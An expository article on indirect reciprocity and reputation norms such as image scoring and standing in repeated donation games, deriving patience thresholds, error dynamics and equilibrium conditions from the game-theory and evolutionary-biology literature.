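# Reputation norms that sustain cooperation in repeated games: image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and reputation reset

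## The repeated donation game and the value of a good reputation

A reputation norm is a shared rule that members of a community use to judge one another's conduct and decide whom to help. Game theorists and biologists study such norms because they may explain why people cooperate with strangers. Two neighbours who trade favours every week don't need one, because the threat of losing future favours keeps both of them helping. That threat doesn't work between people who meet only once. But if the people someone meets later learn how she behaved, they can reward or punish her for it. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity, and the neighbours' arrangement direct reciprocity. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the economic theory, gives the example of eBay. Buyers and sellers there often deal with each other only once, but a cheated buyer can leave a bad rating,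 which may drive away later customers.

The theory comes from both economics and biology. Wolitzky traces the theory of repeated games with random matching to Rosenthal's *Sequences of Games with Varying Opponents* (1979), which studied players who face one opponent after another. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community of patient people can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with conduct. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite's *Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (1995) proved a similar result for infinitely large populations. Biologists came to the subject through the study of the evolution of morality, in which Richard Alexander wrote about indirect reciprocity in 1987. They also took up the economist Robert Sugden's idea of "good standing", which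 a player keeps when she refuses to help someone who has lost his. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced the field's best-known mathematical model in 1998. Wolitzky notes that biologists still tend to compare a few fixed strategies and track which of them spread, while economists look for all the equilibria that exist when players may choose any strategy.

### The game and its timing

The donation game has two players, a donor and a recipient. The donor can help, which costs her c and gives the recipient b, or refuse, in which case both get nothing. The recipient makes no choice. Since b is greater than c, helping raises the players' total payoff by b − c, but the donor bears the whole cost. A donor who plays once and cares only about her own payoff will therefore refuse.

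A very large population plays the donation game repeatedly, with new random pairs of donors and recipients each period. The same two people almost never meet twice, so nobody can repay a favour or a slight in person. The timing follows *Social Norms for Online Communities* (Zhang, Park and van der Schaar, 2011), which models a community whose members ask one another for services. In every period each player is donor once and recipient once, usually with two different partners. All donors choose at the same moment, and reputations change only at the end of the period, so a donor's choice cannot affect what she receives in that period. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player earns 2 per period if everybody helps and 0 if nobody does.

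Some models instead let the two people in a match decide simultaneously whether to help each other. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which each person gets b − c if both help, a lone refuser gets b, a lone helper gets −c, and both get 0 if both refuse. Helping lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the partner does. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, call this a knife-edge case, because in a general prisoner's dilemma the temptation to defect may be larger or smaller when the partner defects too. This difference matters a good deal for norms that judge acts alone.

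Players discount future payoffs by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff of x next period is worth δx today. A payoff of x in every period from now on is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ). The discount factor reflects both impatience and the risk of leaving the game. Zhang and colleagues write it as β(1 − α), where β measures patience alone and α is the share of members who leave after each period. In their numerical examples, β is 0.8 and α is 0.1, so δ is 0.72. If everyone always helps, each player receives 2 per period, which is worth 2/0.28, or about 7.1, in total at that value of δ, and 4 at δ = 1/2.

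### Reputations, norms and mistakes

A donor knows nothing about the recipient except his reputation, which in the simplest case is either good or bad. A norm consists of two rules. The assessment rule sets a donor's new reputation after others have observed her act. The action rule determines whether a donor should help, given her own reputation and the recipient's. Many norms in the literature share one action rule (help good recipients and refuse bad ones, regardless of one's own reputation) and differ only in their assessment rules.

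Under a first-order norm, a donor's new reputation depends only on whether they helped. Image scoring, for example, makes every helper good and every refuser bad. Under a second-order norm, it also depends on the recipient's reputation, so a donor can refuse a bad recipient and keep a good reputation, which is called a justified refusal. Third-order norms add the donor's own previous reputation. An assessment rule assigns good or bad to each case it distinguishes. There are two cases at the first order, four at the second and eight at the third, which gives 4, 16 and 256 possible rules. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, counts 4,096 combinations of third-order assessment rules with action rules, most of them nonsensical.

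The basic theory assumes that assessment is public, so that at any moment the whole community shares one opinion of each player. Taken literally, this would require everyone to watch everything. Sigmund gives the usual weaker reading, in which one observer sees each act and the rest adopt that observer's verdict. A central rating system would work equally well. Clark and colleagues point out that working out a person's standing from raw facts requires knowing how she treated her partners, how those partners had treated theirs, and so on without end. With a public reputation, people don't have to trace this history. If each observer keeps a private opinion instead, people who follow the same norm can disagree about who is good.

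Two kinds of error can disturb the system. An assessment error gives a donor the wrong reputation, either bad after an act that should have earned a good one or the reverse. Under public assessment, everyone then shares the mistaken view. An implementation error occurs when a donor intends to help but fails, for example because they turn out to lack the means. In most models, an intended refusal never fails.

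Even very rare errors matter for the theory. If everyone starts with a good reputation and nobody ever errs, everyone helps and stays good. No donor ever meets a bad recipient, so how she would treat one makes no observable difference. Once mistakes happen, a few people are bad at any time, and donors must repeatedly decide whether to help them. Donors then need a reason to follow the norm in those meetings too.

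### Two kinds of equilibrium and a test

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another strategy while the others keep to theirs. This condition applies only to the course of play that the strategies produce. In a perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating after any history, even one in which someone has already deviated. Economists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium in games where everyone sees all past moves.

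Suppose Ann and Ben meet every period and each decides whether to help the other. Helping gives the partner b = 3 and lowers the helper's payoff by c = 1, and the discount factor is δ = 1/2. If both play tit-for-tat, they help in the first period and then copy each other's last act, so they always help. Each earns 2 per period, which has a present value of 4. Neither can do better by deviating, because a player who helps gives up 1 now but gets back 3 one period later, worth 1.5 today. Both playing tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

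Now suppose that Ben refused last period while Ann helped. Tit-for-tat requires Ann to refuse this period and Ben to help, because each copies the other's last move. Next period Ann helps and Ben refuses, and they keep alternating. Ann earns 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, which is worth 3.33. If she instead overlooks Ben's refusal once and helps, both of them help from then on, and she gets 4. Retaliating would leave her two thirds of a unit worse off, so a self-interested Ann would not do it, and tit-for-tat is therefore not a perfect equilibrium.

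A harsher strategy does better. Under grim trigger both help as long as neither has ever refused, and after any refusal both refuse for ever. While the record is clean, Ann gets 4 by helping; if she refuses she gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. Once somebody has refused, Ben will never help her again, so an act of help would cost her 1 and return nothing. She has no reason to deviate in either situation, and grim trigger is perfect. For general values the first comparison requires the saving c to be no larger than the stream of b − c that she gives up from next period on:

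c ≤ δ(b − c)/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ c/b.

In each of these comparisons, the player changed a single act and then returned to the strategy. By the one-shot deviation test, a set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium if and only if no player, after any history, gains by doing this. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for reputation norms. Suppose that some elaborate plan of deviations were profitable. Because payoffs in the far future count for almost nothing, the plan would still be profitable if the player returned to the strategy after some finite number of periods. Either the last deviation in this shortened plan is profitable by itself, or the player can drop it at no loss and consider the one before. Working backwards, she must reach a single profitable deviation.

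Reputations make the test very short. The past affects a donor's prospects only through her own current reputation, and her obligations only through her reputation and the recipient's. With two possible reputations, there are therefore four situations to check. If the norm doesn't depend on the donor's own reputation, there are only two, facing a good recipient or a bad one. The population is also so large that one person's deviation doesn't change the overall mix of good and bad players.

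### What a good reputation is worth

The test depends on how much being good rather than bad next period adds to a player's total future payoff. Suppose that donors help only good recipients, and that a donor's new reputation depends on the act and perhaps on the recipient, but not on the donor's old reputation. This holds for all first-order and second-order norms with the usual action rule.

Compare two players at the start of a period who differ only in that one is good and the other bad. As recipients they fare differently. The good player gets b and the bad player gets nothing. As donors they are in exactly the same position: they have the same chance of meeting a good recipient, they treat him in the same way, and they earn the same new reputation for it. By the end of the period nothing distinguishes them any more. Let W stand for all that they have in common, namely the expected cost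 of the help they give this period and the discounted value of everything later. Then

V(good) = b + W and V(bad) = W, so V(good) − V(bad) = b.

A good reputation is worth only b, the benefit of receiving help once, because the player must earn it again each time she acts as donor. Kim and Murase (2025) give the same explanation in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, where a reputation under a second-order norm lasts for only one round as a recipient. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derive the value b as a special case of a longer formula that also covers third-order norms, under which reputations can persist.

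Now put a donor in front of a good recipient, under a norm by which helping him makes her good and refusing him makes her bad. If she helps, she pays c and enters the next period good. If she refuses, she pays nothing and enters it bad. Helping is at least as good when −c + δV(good) is at least δV(bad), and since the two values differ by b, this means

δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is 1/3. At δ = 1/2, the donor gives up 1 for a reputation worth 1.5 today, so helping leaves her 0.5 better off. At δ = 0.3, the same reputation is worth 0.9, so she does better to refuse. Helping requires very little patience in this example. If δ were only the probability of another period, a value of 1/3 would mean that the donor could expect to stay for 1.5 periods, including the present one.

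This is the same threshold that Ann and Ben needed, so public reputations let strangers cooperate on the same terms as a pair who meet for as long as they stay in the game. Sigmund makes the same observation about the biologists' models, in which helpers who discriminate can hold out against people who never help if c/b is less than the probability of another round, whether or not that round brings the same partner. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, reach the same threshold by studying programs that learn from their own payoffs. They asked when such learners keep to the "leading eight", the eight norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa had singled out as able to sustain a high level of cooperation. When the learners see all reputations and experiment very rarely, each of the eight is stable if and only if δ is greater than c/b. The inequality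 is strict because Geng and colleagues require the prescribed act to be strictly better than the alternative, and at δ = c/b a donor is indifferent.

The argument so far covers only a donor who meets a good recipient. In a perfect equilibrium, she must also be willing to refuse a bad one. Refusing saves her c, but under some assessment rules it leaves her with a worse reputation than helping would. Image scoring is one such rule because it marks down every refusal, so she may prefer to help the bad recipient.

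The value b also depends on good and bad players behaving alike as donors. Glynatsi and colleagues describe a family of third-order norms, the "secondary sixteen", in which they behave differently. Under these norms, a bad donor refuses to help even a good recipient, and the refusal restores her good reputation. A player who is bad for one period therefore misses b as a recipient but saves c as a donor. A good reputation is then worth only b − c, which weakens the incentive to keep it. The threshold for δ rises to c/(b − c), or 1/2 in the running example. If b is no more than twice c, no player with δ below 1 is patient enough.

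Mistakes raise the threshold too. Suppose that observers attach the wrong reputation with probability μ. A donor who helps a good recipient then comes out good with probability 1 − μ, and one who refuses him with probability μ, so that helping improves her chances by 1 − 2μ instead of by certainty. Suppose also that intended help fails with probability ν and that observers treat the failure as a refusal. A good player can then expect only (1 − ν)b as a recipient. The donor's own chance of failing lowers her expected cost and her expected gain in reputation in the same proportion, so it cancels. What remains is

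δ ≥ c/[b(1 − ν)(1 − 2μ)].

Without discounting, this is the condition Glynatsi and colleagues derive for simple standing and stern judging, the two second-order norms among the leading eight. If both error rates are one in ten, the threshold for b = 3 and c = 1 rises from 0.33 to 0.46.

### Why no norm can do with less patience

A more elaborate norm might have ten levels of reputation or keep a record of everything a player has ever done. It still could not secure help in every match below δ = c/b. If everyone always helps, a donor who is about to pay c can look forward to b − c in every later period, which is worth δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) today. Alternatively she can refuse now and go on refusing for ever. The worst that the others can do to her is to refuse as well, so this plan gives her at least zero from now on. She will help only if

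−c + δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ 0,

and this is again δb ≥ c. The argument makes no use of how reputations work. It rules out any Nash equilibrium with universal help, and so any perfect one. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.3, the future of universal help is worth 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, which does not cover a cost of 1.

The bound closes a gap in Zhang and colleagues' results. They show that universal help is possible without errors whenever c/b is at most δ, but they state a looser necessary condition, that c/b is at most δ/(1 − δ). In the example, these two conditions leave open whether universal help is possible when δ is between 1/4 and 1/3. It is impossible throughout that range, because a player would do better by refusing for ever.

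The result is stronger in a closed population, which nobody enters or leaves, because there can be no help at all if δ is below c/b. Each person who helps must expect future gains worth at least c to her today, and nobody's expected future can be worth less than zero, because anyone can refuse to help forever. If help occurs in a fraction H of matches at its peak, those who help at the peak need future gains worth at least cH in total, while the whole population can gain at most δ(b − c)H/(1 − δ). Both conditions can hold only if δ ≥ c/b or H is zero. This argument doesn't work when members come and go, because newcomers can help older members without having received anything themselves.

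The bound depends on refusal being the harshest thing one player can do to another. Kim and Murase, and Glynatsi and colleagues, also study games in which a donor can pay to inflict a loss on the recipient. An offender's payoff can then fall below zero, and this threat can sustain help at values of δ where withholding help would not be enough.

### How timing moves the threshold

The definition of a round varies among papers on reputation. In many, including the one by Glynatsi and colleagues, a round is a single donation game in which a player is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient. Glynatsi and colleagues do not discount future payoffs. With a discount factor, a good reputation is worth less than the benefit b, because a player may have to wait before anyone can reward it.

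Let D be the value of being good instead of bad at the start of such a round. With probability one half the player is a recipient. She then gains b from being good, and since she has not acted, she takes her reputation into the next round, where the difference is again worth D, or δD today. With probability one half she is a donor, her act overwrites her reputation, and the difference vanishes. So

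D = ½(b + δD), which gives D = b/(2 − δ).

Helping a good recipient pays when δD ≥ c, that is, when

δ ≥ 2c/(b + c).

For b = 3 and c = 1, the bound 2c/(b + c) is 1/2, compared with 1/3 when each player has both roles every period. This bound is also sharp, because universal help now yields an average of (b − c)/2 per round, and replacing b − c with this figure in the argument about refusing for ever gives 2c/(b + c) again.

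| b/c | Donor once and recipient once per period | Donor or recipient with probability ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

As δ approaches 1, D approaches b, matching the undiscounted result of Glynatsi and colleagues. In their model, a player has on average one turn as recipient before her next turn as donor. The timing of the recipient turn matters only to impatient players, for whom the uncertain wait reduces the effective discount factor from δ to δ/(2 − δ), for example from 1/2 to 1/3. If roles alternated strictly, the wait would always be one round and the threshold would return to c/b.

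Infrequent observation has a similar effect. Kim and Murase consider a community that sees each act only with probability q and leaves the donor's reputation unchanged when it sees nothing. One might expect this to weaken the incentive to help. They find that it makes no difference: a donor's act is less likely to count, but a reputation, once assigned, lasts correspondingly longer, and the two effects cancel exactly. Their model has no discounting, however. With a discount factor, and each player again donor and recipient once per period, a good reputation is worth b/(1 − δ(1 − q)), an act of help secures it only with probability q, and the threshold becomes

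δ ≥ c/[c + q(b − c)].

The minimum discount factor for cooperation is c/b when the community sees every act. With b = 3 and c = 1, it rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when the community sees half of the acts, and to 0.83 when it sees one in ten. Very patient players can still cooperate however rarely others watch them, so this part of Kim and Murase's result still holds. Reputations last longer when fewer acts are seen, but for less patient players this doesn't make up for the lower chance of being seen, because much of the extra reward arrives late.

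## Image scoring: judging people by what they did, whoever it was done to

Image scoring rates donors as good if they help and bad if they refuse, whoever the recipient is. To decide whether to help Ben, Ann therefore only needs to know what he did the last time he was a donor.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) proposed image scoring in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, using a finer scale than good and bad. Each player has a score that starts at 0, rises by one point when she helps and falls by one when she refuses. Receiving help doesn't change it. Each player also has a strategy, a whole number k, and helps recipients whose score is at least k. In the simulations, scores ran from −5 to +5 and k from −5 to +6, so a player with k = −5 helped everybody and one with k = +6 helped nobody. Strategies with k at or below 0 counted as cooperative, because players using them help newcomers.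 The strictest of these is k = 0, where players refuse to help anyone who has refused more often than they have helped.

### The 1998 simulations

The first simulation had 100 players, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, so a recipient gained ten times what the donor gave up. In each generation the computer drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, which gave each player 2.5 meetings on average and almost no chance of meeting the same partner twice. Players then had offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The offspring inherited their parent's strategy but started with a score of 0. The population began with a random mix of strategies. After 150 generations nearly everyone used k = 0, and after 166 no other strategy was left. Nowak and Sigmund found it striking that so few meetings were enough to produce this result. A defector who has only two meetings can suffer for a refusal only if he is the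 donor in the first and the recipient in the second, which happens one time in four.

Mutation made cooperation less stable. In a second set of simulations, with 300 pairs per generation, each child had a one in a thousand chance of using a random strategy instead of its parent's. The population then cycled between cooperation and defection. Players with k = 0 or k = −1 kept defectors out for a while. But when nearly everyone helps, a player who helps indiscriminately does as well as one who checks scores first, so unconditional helpers became more common by chance. Defectors could then exploit them and spread, until discriminating players drove the defectors out again. Cooperative periods lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers.

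These simulations assumed that everyone knew everyone's score. Nowak and Sigmund also tried a version in which about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each meeting and each player kept her own list of scores. Cooperative strategies then made up 90% of a population of 20 on average, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Ten onlookers are a smaller share of a larger group, so a donor there is less likely to have seen how the recipient treated others.

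The two-level version of image scoring can be solved exactly. Suppose that a population contains only discriminators, who follow image scoring, and defectors, who never help. A discriminator knows the recipient's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Discriminators can keep defectors out only if q is greater than c/b and the average number of rounds in a lifetime is greater than (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 1, c = 0.1 and full information, about 1.2 rounds are enough. If everyone knows every reputation, the second condition requires the probability of another round to exceed 2c/(b + c). No norm could sustain universal help with a lower threshold when a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so image scoring does as well as any norm could against defectors alone.

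Unconditional helpers change the picture. In their companion paper, *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund followed all three types in a model where each player is donor and recipient once per round. Take lives of exactly two rounds, with b = 3 and c = 1. While there are no defectors, discriminators and unconditional helpers behave alike and earn the same, so their shares drift at random. What happens when a few defectors arrive depends on how far the drift has gone:

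- If discriminators make up more than two thirds of the population, the defectors die out at once.
- If discriminators make up between half and two thirds, defectors multiply at first at the expense of the unconditional helpers. They then find themselves surrounded by discriminators and disappear, which leaves discriminators more common than before.
- If discriminators make up less than half, defectors take over.

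Cooperation is safer when defectors try to invade often, because each failed invasion raises the share of discriminators. Defectors succeed only if the gap between invasions is long enough for that share to drift below one half.

### Why refusing a bad recipient does not pay

Unconditional helpers spread by chance in the simulations because they do no worse than discriminators. But once some people are bad, a patient player does strictly better by helping everyone. The trouble arises because a discriminator who punishes a low scorer by refusing to help him also lowers her own score, as Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged in their first paper.

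In the basic game, where each player is donor once and recipient once per period, a donor is willing to help a good recipient if δb ≥ c, as the previous section showed. When she faces a bad recipient, she follows the norm if refusing is at least as good as helping. Under image scoring her act has the same effect on her reputation as before, so the inequality simply turns round:

δV(bad) ≥ −c + δV(good), which requires δb ≤ c.

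Both conditions hold only if δ is exactly c/b, which is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. Suppose instead that δ is 0.9 and that Ann meets Ben, who refused somebody last period. Helping him costs her 1 and gives her a good reputation, which will bring her 3 next period, worth 2.7 today. She is therefore 1.7 better off if she helps, although the norm requires her to refuse. At δ = 0.2, a good reputation is worth only 0.6 today, so she is better off refusing Ben, but she would also refuse a recipient with a good reputation.

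Greater patience therefore makes the problem worse, since a bad reputation then does Ann more harm. The problem arises because nothing she cares about depends on whether Ben is good or bad. She gives up the same amount by helping him and earns the same reputation either way. If she strictly prefers to help one recipient, she prefers to help them all, so she is willing to treat them differently only if she is indifferent between helping and refusing.

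Image scoring is still a Nash equilibrium for any δ of at least c/b, provided that everyone starts with a good reputation and nobody makes mistakes. Everybody helps in every period because they expect the next donor to refuse them if they don't, so nobody ever has to carry out the threat. But the threat is not credible, because the next donor would gain by helping a player who had refused. Players who foresee this have no reason to fear a bad reputation, and so no reason to help. Tit-for-tat between Ann and Ben has the same weakness, and it too is a perfect equilibrium only when δ equals c/b.

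A longer scale of scores doesn't remove the problem. If everyone uses k = 0 and Ann's score is 3, she can refuse three times and still be helped, so she has less reason to help than a player with a score of 0. Her best choice now depends on her own score, but it still doesn't depend on Ben's. Nowak and Sigmund found a similar effect when they allowed strategies that used both scores. With full information, the most common strategy was to help if the recipient's score was at least 0 and the donor's own score was below 1. Players who used it built up one spare point and then stopped helping until they had lost it. When strategies used only the donor's own score, donors helped in fewer than 0.1% of meetings. A player does best to consider only her own score as long as others consider it when deciding whether to help her, but if all players consider only their own scores, a high score brings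 no reward.

Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein made this objection in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001). They argued that a self-interested donor should care about her own score and has no reason to care about the recipient's. They also simulated evolution in a population divided into groups, and found that a strategy based on Sugden's idea of good standing did better than image scoring. The inequalities above explain this result, because if a justified refusal no longer damages Ann's good reputation, she saves 1 by refusing Ben and loses nothing.

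### What mistakes do to the share of good players

Mistakes give some people bad reputations, so donors must decide whether to carry out the empty threat to refuse them help. Mistakes also damage cooperation when everyone follows the norm without considering incentives.

Let g be the share of good players, and suppose that the community assigns the wrong reputation after a fraction μ of all acts. A donor meets a good recipient with probability g, helps, and comes out good unless there is an error. With probability 1 − g she meets a bad recipient, refuses, and comes out good only if there is an error. Next period's share of good players is therefore

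g′ = g(1 − μ) + (1 − g)μ.

For any μ above zero, this share stays constant only at g = 1/2. Glynatsi and colleagues' general formula for the long-run share of good players under public assessment gives the same answer for image scoring. At g = 1/2, half of all meetings end in refusal, so with b = 3 and c = 1 the average payoff falls from 2 per period to 1. Rarer errors only delay the decline. The distance between g and 1/2 shrinks by a fraction 2μ each period, so it halves in about 34 periods if μ is 1% and in about 346 periods if μ is 0.1%.

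Rare errors do so much damage because a single wrong mark can start a chain of bad reputations. Suppose the community wrongly marks Ben as bad. The next donor he meets refuses him and becomes bad herself, while Ben helps someone and becomes good again. The next donor to meet her then refuses her and becomes bad in turn. Each bad reputation produces one new bad reputation per period, and only another error can end the chain. New errors keep starting such chains, and the number of bad players stops growing only when half the players are bad, because errors that turn refusers good are then as common as errors that turn helpers bad.

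The result is worse if intended help sometimes fails but refusals never turn into help. If help fails with probability ν and everyone treats the failure as a refusal, then

g′ = (1 − ν)g,

and the share of good players falls to zero. Every failure starts a new chain and nothing ever ends one. With both kinds of error, the long-run share is μ/[1 − (1 − ν)(1 − 2μ)]. If both rates are equal and small, this is about one third.

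| Periods since everyone was good | Wrong assessments, 1% | Failed help, 1% | Both, 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 68% | 61% | 48% |
| 100 | 57% | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 50% | 5% | 34% |

These figures describe a closed population whose members never leave. If a tenth of the members leave each period and newcomers arrive with good reputations, about 92% of players are good in the long run, even when 1% of help fails. Players in the 1998 simulations had even shorter lives, and every newborn started with a score of 0. Having more than two reputation levels can also help a community recover. Nowak and Sigmund concluded from numerical calculations that when all players use k = 0 and scores have no upper or lower limit, help eventually becomes universal unless more than about 74% of players start below 0. In the two-level version without errors, by contrast, the share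 of good players does not change.

Turnover slows the decay but does not fix the incentive problem. With μ = 1%, δ = 0.9 and half the players bad in the long run, a single player who switches to helping everybody loses 1 whenever she meets a bad recipient. Helping also raises her chance of a good reputation by 98 percentage points, which is worth about 2.65, so she gains about 1.65 on balance, in every second period on average. With errors, image scoring is no longer even a Nash equilibrium, except at one value of δ.

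### Whether a mixed population can survive

If unconditional helpers do better than discriminators when discriminators are common, the two types might settle into a stable mixture with enough discriminators to keep defectors out. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, tested this idea with a model in which help sometimes fails and there is a constant probability of another round. They found that defectors can invade the mixture, and concluded that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when there are errors. The standing strategy was evolutionarily stable in their model, meaning that rare players with a different strategy do worse than the rest and so cannot spread.

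Fishman soon qualified this result, finding that the mixture can resist defectors if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, objected that outside a laboratory people don't all start at the same time. In their model, players enter one by one and meet others at random times. The mixture then fails whether the number of rounds is fixed, random or infinite, which strengthens the case against image scoring.

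Their argument is short. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's reputation, that intended help succeeds with probability r, and that a share z of the population discriminates. A player who tries to help pays c with probability r. If the help succeeds, the discriminators will try to help her in the next round, and they too succeed with probability r. Leaving aside the first round and any discounting, an attempt to help therefore brings a net gain of

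−cr + br²z.

Unconditional helpers make this attempt in every round, discriminators only when they meet a good recipient, and defectors never make it. The three types otherwise earn the same, so when the gain is positive, unconditional helpers earn the most, followed by discriminators and then defectors. Unconditional helpers become more common and the share of discriminators falls, until the gain reaches zero at z = c/(br). With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.9, this happens when discriminators make up 37% of the population.

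At that point discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors all earn the same, so selection does not remove a small group of defectors. If the share of discriminators then falls slightly by chance, the gain from helping turns negative and defectors take over the population. This is the same exact balance between c and δb as before, but now the population drifts towards it. Players could also produce this balance by each helping bad recipients with a fixed probability, as in generous scoring. Brandt and Sigmund found that their conclusion holds under several changes to the model, including different error rates for different strategies and discriminators who refuse to help strangers.

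The same paper proposes a solution that depends on people knowing more of the others as they grow older. Brandt and Sigmund took the idea from Mohtashemi and Mui, in whose model a recipient gains the donor's acquaintances along with the help. A discriminator who knows more people recognises more bad recipients, so she refuses more often each round. Each refusal saves her the payoff she would give up by helping, while the punishments she receives in a round are for the previous round's refusals, which were fewer. This advantage lets her do as well as unconditional helpers even when helping brings a positive gain, and at that point both types earn more than defectors.

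Suppose that players know 80% of recipients' reputations on average, but that the average was 70% one round earlier in their lives. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.9, discriminators and unconditional helpers now do equally well when discriminators make up 53% of the population. At that mix, unconditional helpers earn about 0.13 more per round than defectors, except in their first round, when helping earns no reward yet. If lives are long enough to make up for that round, small groups of defectors die out. Defectors can still hold a population they already dominate, so this explains how cooperation by image scoring might last but not how it would begin. Brandt and Sigmund remark that it also implies people should become less generous with age.

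Image scoring does somewhat better in simulations than in these equations. *The logic of reprobation* (Brandt and Sigmund 2004) compared scoring, standing and other ways of judging refusals in simulations where each player kept their own opinions of all the others. Standing did better by most measures, but scoring could also sustain cooperation despite errors. The comparison depended on details such as how the number of meetings varied from player to player, so it is hard to say which result would carry over to a real community. Still, the simulations count against the claim that errors always destroy cooperation under image scoring. According to *Evolutionary stability of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, cooperation can also be stable when attempts to help sometimes fail, if donors see more than one of a recipient's past acts.

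Another possibility is to let donors choose whom to help. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, compared the usual random pairing with a model in which a donor could help any member of her group or nobody. Random pairing produced the familiar cycles of cooperation and defection, whereas partner choice produced almost complete cooperation. If Ann could choose her recipient, she could pass over Ben and earn her good reputation by helping someone else.

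## When judging by actions alone can sustain cooperation

Image scoring fails in the donation game because a donor gains the same amount by refusing whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad. In some other games, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does, and a record of each player's own actions can then be enough to sustain cooperation.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two players see each other's records and then choose at the same moment. Let g be what a player gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates, and l what she gains by defecting against a partner who defects. Her record lists only her own acts, so a defection costs her the same in future whoever the partner was. Call this cost, the discounted value of a clean record, Δ. She is willing to cooperate with a cooperator if Δ is at least g, and to defect against a defector if Δ is at most l. For both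 choices to be strictly better than the alternative, we need

g < Δ < l.

When two players play the donation game in both directions, helping costs each of them c whatever the other does. Therefore g and l both equal c, and no value of Δ lies strictly between them. Under image scoring Δ = δb, so the two weak conditions both hold only when δ = c/b, the knife-edge case from the previous section.

Price competition is different because charging the low price gains a trader more when the rival also charges it. Suppose a trader competes with a new rival each day, and each can charge 10 or 6 for the one item the day's only customer wants. The cheaper trader makes the sale, and at equal prices each makes it half the time. Cooperating here means charging 10. Undercutting a rival who charges 10 raises a trader's expected takings from 5 to 6, so g = 1. Matching a rival who charges 6 raises them from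 0 to 3, so l = 3.

Suppose that traders with clean records charge 10 next to each other, and that anyone who has ever charged 6 keeps charging 6 and faces rivals who do the same. A clean record is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 a day from tomorrow on, so its discounted value is Δ = 2δ/(1 − δ). This lies between 1 and 3 if δ is between 1/3 and 0.6. Above 0.6, a trader values her clean record enough to charge 10 even next to a rival who is about to undercut her, so the threat against undercutters no longer works.

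*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a technique called threading to deal with players who are too patient. Players divide time into N interleaved games and consider only what a partner did in earlier periods of the same game. An act today then affects later play only every N periods, so the effective discount factor falls from δ to δ^N. With δ = 0.9, any N from 5 to 10 brings it into the required range.

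### Why g must be smaller than l

Clark and colleagues prove that if g is at least as large as l, the only strict equilibrium with first-order records is for everybody always to defect. In a strict equilibrium, two players with identical records must act alike when they meet. If both cooperate, a clean record must be worth more than g to them. It is then also worth more than l, so they would cooperate with a defector too. If both defect, a clean record must be worth less than l, and therefore less than g, so they would defect against a cooperator too. Every player therefore treats all partners alike. Since nobody responds to records, a clean one is worth nothing, and everyone does best to defect.

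When g is strictly greater than l, no equilibrium without randomisation can sustain cooperation. This is often the case when firms compete in quantities. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, add that strict cooperation is impossible if players can erase their records.

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, constructed an equilibrium in which players sustain cooperation by randomising. They see everything their partner has done but nothing about how that partner's earlier partners behaved. A defection makes future partners less likely to cooperate, by just enough to cancel what the defector gained. Players are therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so they have no reason to depart from the strategy. The equilibrium also works in finite populations and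 when players make mistakes in carrying out their actions.

Takahashi's result is fragile because it relies on this indifference. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that it fails if looking up a partner's past costs even a tiny amount, because an indifferent player then won't look. Awaya restores cooperation by letting players talk to each other at no cost.

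Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found another weakness by adding a small fraction of committed players, who follow a fixed strategy regardless of payoff. A partner with many past defections is then more likely to defect again, so players are no longer indifferent. If g is greater than l, players gain most by defecting against partners who are likely to cooperate. Habitual defectors therefore receive at least as much cooperation as anyone else, and they also gain by defecting. Always defecting is the only equilibrium that remains, provided that players respond only to what they see of the partner. If players can also consider the date or their own past, Heller and Mohlin can rule out only full cooperation.

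They show that full cooperation is possible when very patient players see a random sample of k past acts, g is less than l, and k is at least 2. Essentially one pattern of behaviour supports it. Players cooperate if they see no defections, defect if they see two or more, and defect with a probability between 0 and 1/k if they see exactly one. If everyone forgave a single defection, a player could defect now and then at almost no risk, but if everyone punished it, each defection would appear in about k later samples and provoke about k more defections. In the price example with k = 2, the probability of punishing a single defection is between 10% and 30% by their formula, depending on what the committed players do.

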